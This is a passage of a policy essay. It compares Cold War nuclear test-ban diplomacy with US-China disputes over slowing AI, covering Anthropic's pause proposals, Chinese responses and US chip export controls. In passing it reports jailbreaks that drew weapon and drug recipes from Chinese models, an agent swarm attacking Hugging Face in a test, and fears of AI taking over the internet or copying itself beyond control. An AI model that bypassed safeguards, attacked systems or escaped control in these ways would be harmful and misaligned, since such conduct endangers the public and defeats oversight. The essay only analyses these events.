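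Gorbachev wanted the publicity too. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign media, thought he had extended the moratorium in August 1986 mainly to increase pressure on Reagan from Western critics. It also noticed his unusual efforts to justify the moratorium to the Soviet public, and thought he might be facing pressure at home to resume testing. Propaganda gestures can be easy to make, but this one seems to have lost him some support on his own side.

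On December 5, 1985, Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration, which had treated the moratorium as a ploy, suddenly began to listen. But the White House replied, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1985), that better verification had to come before any limits. It pointed to its own invitation for Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, which Moscow hadn't accepted. Each side was offering to verify the policy it preferred, which for the Americans was testing under a treaty that allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons and for the Soviets was a halt to all tests.

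### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists found a way out of this. In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a credible third party might check that the Soviets had stopped testing. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) describes the three candidates von Hippel found. An international group of parliamentarians couldn't take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration wouldn't let the US Geological Survey help. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

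On May 28, 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on July 9. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that they had installed about a dozen devices, creating the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

They were there partly to answer a technical objection. Opponents of a test ban said the Soviets could wait for an earthquake and hide an explosion in its signal. But the shaking from a distant earthquake is mostly at low frequencies, while an explosion also produces higher ones. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives an example recorded in Norway in 1979, when instruments showed only an earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz but also showed a half-kiloton Soviet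 test between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the NRDC expected its permanent instruments, 300 feet underground, to detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site.

Hardliners in the Politburo objected to the project because it let foreigners monitor nuclear activities without any American concession, and Gorbachev suggested calling it off. Velikhov told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand, and Velikhov did seek government approval before he signed the agreement. But if the story is roughly right, the project caused a real dispute inside the Soviet government and was not just a show for foreigners.

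The US government was less welcoming. It would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. Richard Perle, who had championed the zero option, publicly criticised the project, but according to the NRDC, some officials quietly helped. Soviet seismologists finally came to Nevada in 1988.

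The stations had more effect on Congress. On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, a congressional aide who had worked on the measure, remembers the vote as "an absolute shock to the system." Negotiators dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit, and Congress didn't force a halt to American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

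*The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* (Cochran, 1989) describes how the American and Soviet teams set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site in September 1987 to measure how well the stations worked. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) conclude in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* that the project showed scientists could detect, locate and measure underground tests, and that Washington had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Both work at the institute that was the Soviet partner, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

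The project disproved the claim that Moscow would never let foreigners near its nuclear sites, and it weakened the argument that small tests were undetectable. It couldn't show what had happened in the 11 months before the instruments arrived. It also couldn't win over an administration that, in von Hippel's view, opposed a ban because it wanted to develop new weapons. If he was right, officials used verification to argue against the moratorium but would have rejected it even if that problem had been solved.

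Soviet openness also confirmed some American accusations. In 1987 Velikhov took American visitors to a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. They concluded that it was an early-warning radar in a place where a 1972 treaty forbade one and that, despite some people's fears, it couldn't direct a missile defence. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

### The plan to abolish nuclear weapons

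In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in three stages. The superpowers would first halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory. Britain, France and China would then join the process, and the last weapons would be eliminated by the end of 1999, with on-site inspectors to confirm it. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, told Reagan that the plan was "largely propaganda" and used Reagan's own dream of a nuclear-free world to try to stop his missile shield. Some of this reaction may have been reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an idea because a rival proposed it. Reagan's advisers thought less of abolition when it came from Gorbachev than Reagan did when he proposed it himself, though many of them disliked it from either man.

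Reagan took the plan more seriously. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) quotes his diary entry that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". At a meeting on February 3 he sounded tougher, saying that the United States should make the Soviets reveal that they weren't serious, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In his diary that day he wrote that he had refused to call the plan a publicity stunt and wanted to work out the details, which would expose it if it was one.

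Adelman's suspicion fits the motives of the men who drafted the plan. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, had ordered work on it in the spring of 1985. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and that a refusal would earn Moscow propaganda points and strengthen its negotiating position. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would still have its advantage in tanks and troops. The drafters of the zero option had thought in much the same way.

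The General Staff also had a more serious reason to want fewer nuclear weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes Soviet studies from 1968 and 1972 that examined an offensive across a Europe hit by nuclear strikes. Official plans called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 was impossible and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. A general who believed this could sincerely want to abolish nuclear weapons and still hope to win a war without them.

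Gorbachev saw a chance to restart the talks, and his spokesman says he used the plan to trap his military into supporting deep cuts. In December 1988 he began to cut the conventional forces that Akhromeyev had hoped would give Moscow the advantage. So a proposal that its drafters meant partly as propaganda helped bring about real disarmament, because Gorbachev wanted more than they did.

### Chinese AI diplomacy

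Western analysts now disagree about China's AI diplomacy in similar terms. In October 2023 Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports UN talks on an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and President Xi Jinping has promised to deepen international cooperation on open source.

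In late 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, warned scientists against taking China's statements about AI safety at face value. It noted that China's 2017 AI plan treated higher international standing as the main benefit of the technology. An official commentary on a newer safety framework said the framework would help win foreign trust and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. The group also got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax from DeepSeek-R1, and detailed recipes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Its researcher Alex Colville concluded that the world should expect "China first, not safety first" when safety conflicts with national strategy.

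*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the case against dismissing China. MIRI is an American group that wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI, so it has reason to hope for a willing partner in Beijing. The memo collects years of official Chinese warnings. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button", and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control and keep AI "always under human control". The memo also cites Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

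Most of this is weak evidence of sincerity, since a government that wanted only prestige could say the same. But the China Media Project's evidence doesn't show that the warnings are insincere. A government can want standing and export markets and still fear an accident, and weak safeguards in 2025 may show that companies were careless or rushed, not that Xi doesn't believe what he says. Public commitments can also give officials who care about safety leverage over colleagues who don't, much as the abolition plan gave Gorbachev leverage over his generals.

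Open-weight releases are even harder to interpret, because a generous government and a purely competitive one could both favour them. They give poorer countries access to the technology, as Beijing says it wants, and let foreign researchers examine the models closely. They also win users for Chinese companies, and nobody can recall a released model that proves dangerous.

Colville advises readers to test their assumptions against what China does, and open weights offer a good test. Suppose a Chinese company found that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and regulators stopped it from publishing the weights. Beijing would lose users and some of the prestige it gets from openness. It might still be acting only to protect itself at home, but its decision would give foreign governments better evidence than another speech would.

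## How Chinese commentators read American calls to slow AI

Chinese reactions to American calls for caution on AI have depended on who was reacting and what else the Americans wanted. Technology media mostly reported the warnings without comment, some scholars at leading universities shared the worry, and state newspapers described the warnings as containment. The attacks were loudest in September 2026, after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for both slower AI progress and tighter chip controls on China.

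### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people have signed it, including Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Amodei did not sign, and Fudan University's study of Anthropic contrasts this with the company's own call for a pause, made in June 2026, when its valuation was at a peak and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

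Amodei has since said he didn't sign the letter because he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His decision not to sign is also poor evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic trailed OpenAI in March 2023, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given it time to catch up, so a company that wanted restraint only for business reasons should have supported the letter. Amodei may have had other selfish reasons not to sign, such as wanting to train larger models himself.

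Chinese technology media reacted calmly to later American warnings. AI Frontiers examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predicted superintelligent AI within a few years, including Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" from January 2026. About 85 percent of the sources summarised the essays without taking a position. Coverage of Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million people. In April, a widely syndicated Chinese commentary discussed a panel held by Senator Bernie Sanders, who, unlike Amodei, does not run an AI company. It stressed his idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

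But many Chinese readers read about Amodei's fear of AI but not that he also feared China. Only 18 percent of the sources on his essay mentioned competition between the United States and China. The financial site Wall Street News translated nearly all of the essay but left out the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translation changed the party's name to "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes such changes mostly to individual editors and calls the coverage sympathetic. A neutral summary doesn't show agreement, though, and readers might have liked the full text less.

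Chinese commentators responded more negatively to Anthropic's accusation in early 2026 that Chinese laboratories had copied its models through distillation. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* collects some of the replies. The business site 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document, timed to help Anthropic in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. A column on the news site Guancha complained that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data taken without permission. It added that Anthropic had made the best possible case for open models by revealing that it could trace queries to individual Chinese researchers.

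Two texts published a day apart in May would have given a Chinese official very different impressions of the purpose of AI safety. In one of them, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published on May 13, Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued that neither country could manage the worst dangers alone (Xiao, 2026). Xiao's main worries were that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and that AI could help small groups misuse biology. The article proposed channels for reporting serious incidents, joint discussions on testing, and more unofficial meetings, where Xiao had noticed that Chinese and American experts shared similar fears.

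On May 14 Anthropic published a policy paper that compared two futures for 2028 and preferred the one in which the United States led China by 12 to 24 months and set the rules. It asked for tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and a campaign to promote American AI abroad. Anthropic described the task as largely deciding "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, accused the company of disparaging Chinese models to make its own look better, using political power against competitors, and seeking government help with foreign sales.

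Anthropic published its pause report on June 4, and Fudan's study of it came two weeks later. The study is more careful than the newspapers, and some of its objections would hold even if Anthropic were entirely sincere. A company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, which is harder for inspectors to find than a missile silo. Thousands of small developers would fall outside any deal, and models would pass through several generations while diplomats negotiated. The study relies heavily on Western critics when it discusses Anthropic's motives, including the analyst Holger Mueller, who asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market or slow its competitors while it caught its breath.

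By late August, state media had taken a harsher tone. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called Anthropic a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It cited a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could send users' locations and identity markers to remote servers without their consent.

### The September dispute

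Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up work on its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet, and hoped that slower progress would give researchers an extra year or two to make models safe.

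Anthropic took the first of Amodei's three steps alone and immediately. It promised to let outside evaluators inspect training as well as finished models and report incidents. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The second step needed agreement from companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law stood in the way, and the third needed agreement from authoritarian governments.

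In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believed these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

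Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The remarks quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) neither name Amodei nor accuse him of containment, although the article presents them as a counterattack. Because Guo speaks for the government, his remarks are the best evidence of its official position, and they did not rule out discussing limits later.

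The commerce ministry was much harsher, but it was responding to an American security bulletin that accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried the ministry's statement on September 9, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. Stan describes the ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, but the ministry had already used almost the same words about the bulletin, and it does not seem to have replied to Amodei separately.

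The ministry's Chinese statement, as reported by 尹 (2026) in *商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断*, went further. It accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies also distil Chinese models, and of using security agencies to serve a few firms. It also offered talks on equal terms about AI risks, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as an excuse to hold Chinese companies back. So a government can believe it is being contained and still want to discuss safety.

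The Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, accused Amodei of using his call for safety as a disguise. Its editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei had made little secret of that aim, since he asked openly for the chip controls. The editorial also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so it accepted that the danger was at least partly real.

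Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) then quotes three experts to develop the charge. Xiang Ligang, who writes on technology policy, saw a contradiction between asking for China's cooperation and trying to widen the lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that when people regard a company's product as decisive for national security, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Xiao Qian, who had argued for cooperation in May, said Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company from cheap Chinese open models.

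An editor chose these experts and their quotations, so they are poor evidence of what Chinese experts think in general. Xiao's case is still informative, because a scholar who takes the danger seriously and wants to work with Americans on it also thought that this American was protecting his business.

On September 16 the paper went further, when experts in Qi's article claimed that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who rejected any moratorium were both trying to contain China. President Trump had just given this claim some support by dismissing calls for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Both camps did want to stay ahead, and both supported some controls. But if calls to go slower and calls to go faster both count as evidence of containment, only the controls can support the theory.

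### Liu Shengyu's post

The most bitter attack came from Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek who writes kernels, the low-level code that lets chips run AI models efficiently. On September 13 he wrote on his personal blog that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He said Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

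Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu's post at length and calls the comparison abhorrent. She reports that the post drew sympathetic coverage in prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, and overwhelmingly supportive comments from Chinese engineers online. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor, as far as she knew, asked Liu to remove it. The post is evidence of a mood among people who build Chinese models, but weak evidence of what their employers or government would sign.

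Liu thought the danger was real. He expected AI to match his own work within a year, and admitted that he had joined a cruel arms race because other companies would carry on if he stopped. Amodei made much the same point to CBS News that day, saying the "toughest dilemma" was that China might not slow down if America did. Both men thought the race was dangerous, but neither was willing to let the other's side win it. Liu proposed giving everyone the best models, which would prevent a monopoly but make any later limit on their use very hard to enforce.

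### The leader's position and its products

The simplest Chinese objection is that Anthropic is ahead. Yuyuan Tantian noted in August that the company's models held the top three places in leading rankings. A slowdown that binds everyone would tend to preserve that position, and Amodei's promise that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead confirms this. But people who are behind also attract suspicion. Musk signed the 2023 letter when he had no competing model, and founded his own AI company the same year. If both those ahead and those behind can benefit from a pause, a person's position in the race is weak evidence of what they believe when they propose one.

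Anthropic also sells products that compete with Chinese ones. Science and Technology Daily cites an analysis that found Anthropic's models dozens of times more expensive to use than DeepSeek's, which would give the company good reason to fear cheap rivals. Karpf, an American critic, makes a similar point about Anthropic's share sale and the $30 trillion market it hopes to serve. By June, Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, had also accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", though he backed Amodei's essay in September.

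The commercial explanation doesn't fit everything Anthropic has done. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere, as Chhabra told the Senate, and it loses customers by doing so. Talking about danger hasn't reliably won it favours either. On June 12, eight days after the pause report, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on national security grounds to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and the company withdrew them from all customers. Fudan University suggested wryly that officials might have read the report. Liu Shaoshan was right that strategic importance can raise a company's value, but it also makes the government more likely to control what the company sells.

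These facts should make a Chinese reader less confident that money is Anthropic's only motive, but they don't make the company look any friendlier. It may turn away Chinese customers at its own expense because it cares more about America's lead in AI than about sales.

### Work for the American military

Fudan's study gives most of the evidence on this point. Anthropic introduced models for national security agencies in June 2025 and won a Pentagon contract the next month. It refused to let its models conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon asked it to drop both limits in early 2026, it declined. The president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court and said the label would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

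That large sacrifice is good evidence that Anthropic will keep some promises even when doing so hurts the company, but it is much less reassuring in Beijing. The ban on surveillance protects Americans, as the Fudan study points out. The study overlooks that a ban on autonomous weapons would also protect the people those weapons might kill. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept using the company's Mythos model. According to a Financial Times report that the study cites, Anthropic sent six engineers to help the agency use the model and design offensive cyber operations.

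China is an obvious possible target of such operations. A Chinese official could believe all of Anthropic's warnings and still refuse to let the company keep its lead, because of how Washington might use it. Anthropic doesn't claim to be neutral. Chhabra testified that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first.

### The releases went on

Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its June report, and Fudan University saw a mismatch between the company's words and its conduct. The report had said that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind and achieve much less, so it made a pause conditional on competitors in several countries doing the same. In September Amodei added that pacing didn't mean halting. Anthropic therefore broke no promise by releasing the models, which it must have begun training well before June,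 but its conditional promise commits it to nothing until those competitors agree to pause too.

Ma Jihua, the telecom analyst in Qi's article, predicted that no company would slow down. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that Amodei and Altman both wrote in the autumn that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman said that this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. If they are telling the truth, Ma was wrong, but a reader in Beijing can't check this from the companies' model releases, which don't show which training runs were delayed.

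Anthropic's embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence. Letting them in gives the company less privacy and might embarrass it, but doesn't reduce its lead, so it doesn't show how much of that lead Anthropic would give up for safety. The evaluators would also have to convince people outside America. METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, is American, and Chinese officials may see no reason to trust it.

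### Slowing down and chip controls together

Xiang's complaint is the hardest to answer because it rests on the text of the proposal. Amodei's position is coherent. He thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so he wants America to slow down only in ways that keep it in front. In the opening example, the leader was at level 10 and gaining one level a year, and the trailing state was at level 8 and gaining two. If the leader alone slows to half a level a year, the trailing state catches up in 16 months instead of 24. If chip controls also hold the trailing state to half a level a year, the gap stays at two levels and the leader can go slowly for years without losing its lead.

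The trailing state gives up one and a half levels of progress a year without having agreed to anything, while the leader gives up half a level. Holding the gap steady would have been enough to let the leader slow down without losing its lead, yet Amodei wanted to widen the gap. He could reply that a bigger lead would provide more time later, but he would be asking China to help provide that time by falling further behind.

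Chinese critics are therefore right about what Amodei wants his chip controls to do, and he doesn't deny it. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS he has "a hawkish position on China" but denied seeking an AI Cold War. The critics go beyond the evidence when they conclude that his warnings about AI must be a cover, because he could fear both AI and Beijing.

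Amodei's wording may have hurt too. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it authoritarian and a grave danger. Gentler wording would probably have helped a little with the public, but it's unlikely to have changed the view of a ministry that could read his proposals on chips.

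### Do Chinese analysts underrate American sincerity?

Zhang argues that political analysts in Beijing often miss how deeply some Americans hold their beliefs and how fiercely those Americans fight among themselves. In her account, the analysts look to balance sheets and polls to explain what Americans do, and search for a coordinated plot against China. She recalls explaining Amodei's views at a machine learning conference in Seoul to a Chinese acquaintance who reads technical papers and works closely with researchers. Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and expects AI to multiply national power, so he wants democracies to lead and supports export controls. The acquaintance found this almost too simple to believe.

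One conversation can't establish how a profession thinks, but the articles from September fit her description. Most of the experts the Global Times quoted attributed Amodei's essay to valuations, market share or protectionism. None seriously considered that he might be frightened. Zhang contrasts this with the United States, where the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation had just alarmed much of the public.

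Recognizing that American calls to slow AI are sincere might not reassure Beijing. If Amodei really fears AI, his warning deserves more attention and he is more likely to keep a deal. But if he is also equally sincere about the danger of a Chinese lead, he will be harder to bargain with than a businessman protecting his prices, who might stop supporting chip controls in exchange for access to the Chinese market. Chinese analysts who look for a financial motive behind his position may therefore be underestimating how firmly he supports containment.

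Some scepticism in China has little to do with American motives. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the idea that Beijing could deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. Someone who believes this will think a slowdown is unnecessary, even if he trusts whoever proposes it. He wouldn't be persuaded by the US giving up its chip controls, but he might be by evidence that a model had copied itself beyond the reach of the authorities. China's security ministry seems more worried, since its head has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks.

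### The Hong Kong forum

In early December, senior Chinese AI figures discussed the American proposals at a governance forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Kanchwala, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that they rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted the pace to be set by evidence and market forces rather than by powerful people with vested interests.

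These men are closer to Chinese policy than Liu Shengyu is, although none of them was announcing policy. They also said more than the Global Times had about what they would accept. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position is fairly close to the speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei had proposed in November. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with such self-improvement.

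Xue Lan, the session's moderator and dean of the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian works, questioned Gao's approach, warning that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If they don't, a rule that applies only to systems with dangerous abilities could take effect too late, and regulators would need to slow development somewhat earlier. Amodei makes a similar case for pacing, but Xue could make it in Hong Kong without anyone suspecting him of protecting an American lead.

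Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. He meant this as an argument against a slowdown, but aviation is a demanding model, because regulators must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. He also called for mandatory incident reporting. After the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. Gong wanted them to implement the mechanism by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng were expected to take this forward, but they don't appear to have met about it at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen.

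## What export controls and promises made at home tell a rival

Officials in Beijing can compare American warnings about AI with what the United States has done since October 2022, when it began restricting China's supply of AI chips. They can also read what American advocates of slowing AI development tell voters and Congress. On both chip controls and slowing down, they will find Americans saying openly that they want to keep China behind.

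### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

On September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim for export controls. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in key technologies. For the most advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*; Sullivan, 2022).

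Suppose the leader makes fifth-generation chips and lets its rival buy the third generation. If the export limit rises with the leader's technology, the rival can buy the fourth generation once the leader reaches the sixth, so the gap stays at two. If the limit stays at the third generation, the gap grows by one with each new generation the leader makes, without any change to the rule.

The export rules of October 7, 2022 restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. They set fixed thresholds, such as 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips. (Smaller features generally mean more powerful chips.) Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make chips beyond those limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, gave mainly military reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced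 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China used such technology for "advanced military systems including weapons of mass destruction", for military planning and for human rights abuses.

Chinese newspapers called the export controls containment, and so did Covington, a Washington law firm. Its note *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) linked the rules to Sullivan's speech and described them as a new approach to "technology containment".

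The Biden administration may well have believed in both the military reason for the controls and the need for a lead. But controls aimed at weapons can stop at the chips that matter for weapons, while a policy of leading by as much as possible has no natural end. A Chinese official trying to tell which aim guided the policy would have wanted to see whether the controls expanded.

### How the rules spread, loosened and tightened again

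The controls did spread, though at first the government still justified them on military grounds. In October 2023 it added a limit on how much computing power a chip packs into a given area, to catch chips designed to stay just under the old threshold. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications", and an exemption for consumer chips supports her claim.

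By December 2024 the bureau's aim was broader. It wanted to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Barnes & Thornburg's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* lists two objectives. The bureau wanted to slow China's development of advanced AI, because it could change warfare, and to restrict the growth of a Chinese chip industry, which would affect many products besides weapons.

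A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. This time officials cited both misuse of AI and American leadership. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned of cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

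President Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but they kept its aim of denying computing power to adversaries. Their AI Action Plan, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, called this "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". But they did not apply controls consistently. They stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That November they suspended another control, on companies owned by blacklisted firms, for a year in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

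The biggest easing of export controls came in January 2026, when the American government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider each application. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions. Sellers had to show that American customers had enough chips, have the chips tested in the United States and make sure that buyers screened their own users. The supply condition protected the American lead, and the screening was meant to keep chips away from the Chinese military. Sales of each chip to China could reach half of its total sales in the United States. According to Lawfare, this would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026 and enough to train models as good as the best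 American ones.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed restricted, so the sales were a partial return to the sliding scale. A government that put containment above everything else would probably not have allowed them, and neither would one that thought such chips were about to produce uncontrollable AI. Money is a simpler explanation, since Trump had announced the sales on condition that the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

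The government then tightened the rules again. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 750 H200 chips. Exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now generally need licences because officials fear that chips sent there will end up serving China. The same rule formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to prevent uses that "threaten U.S. national security". It also called the United States the global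 leader in the technology and promised to promote American products abroad.

Over four years, officials justified the controls mostly by citing what China's army, spies or police might do with AI. They also spoke openly, though less often, about staying ahead. They rarely mentioned the danger at the centre of Amodei's September essay, that people could lose control of AI systems. So even a Chinese official who believed every announcement would have had little reason to see the chip controls as protection against runaway AI. Meanwhile, no federal law limited how fast American companies could improve their models, and in November 2026 Amodei was still proposing one.

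### Safety limits that depend on nationality

A letter of June 12, 2026, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

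The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic said it had received no details of the security concern (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

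A model that can break into computers is dangerous no matter who uses it. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using one while a London hospital lost the chance to look for weaknesses in its own network. Officials worried only about the danger might have limited access to people they had vetted, of any nationality. But the department may have restricted access by nationality because the law it had available was export law, which covers transfers to foreigners and gives the department little power over what Americans do with a product at home.

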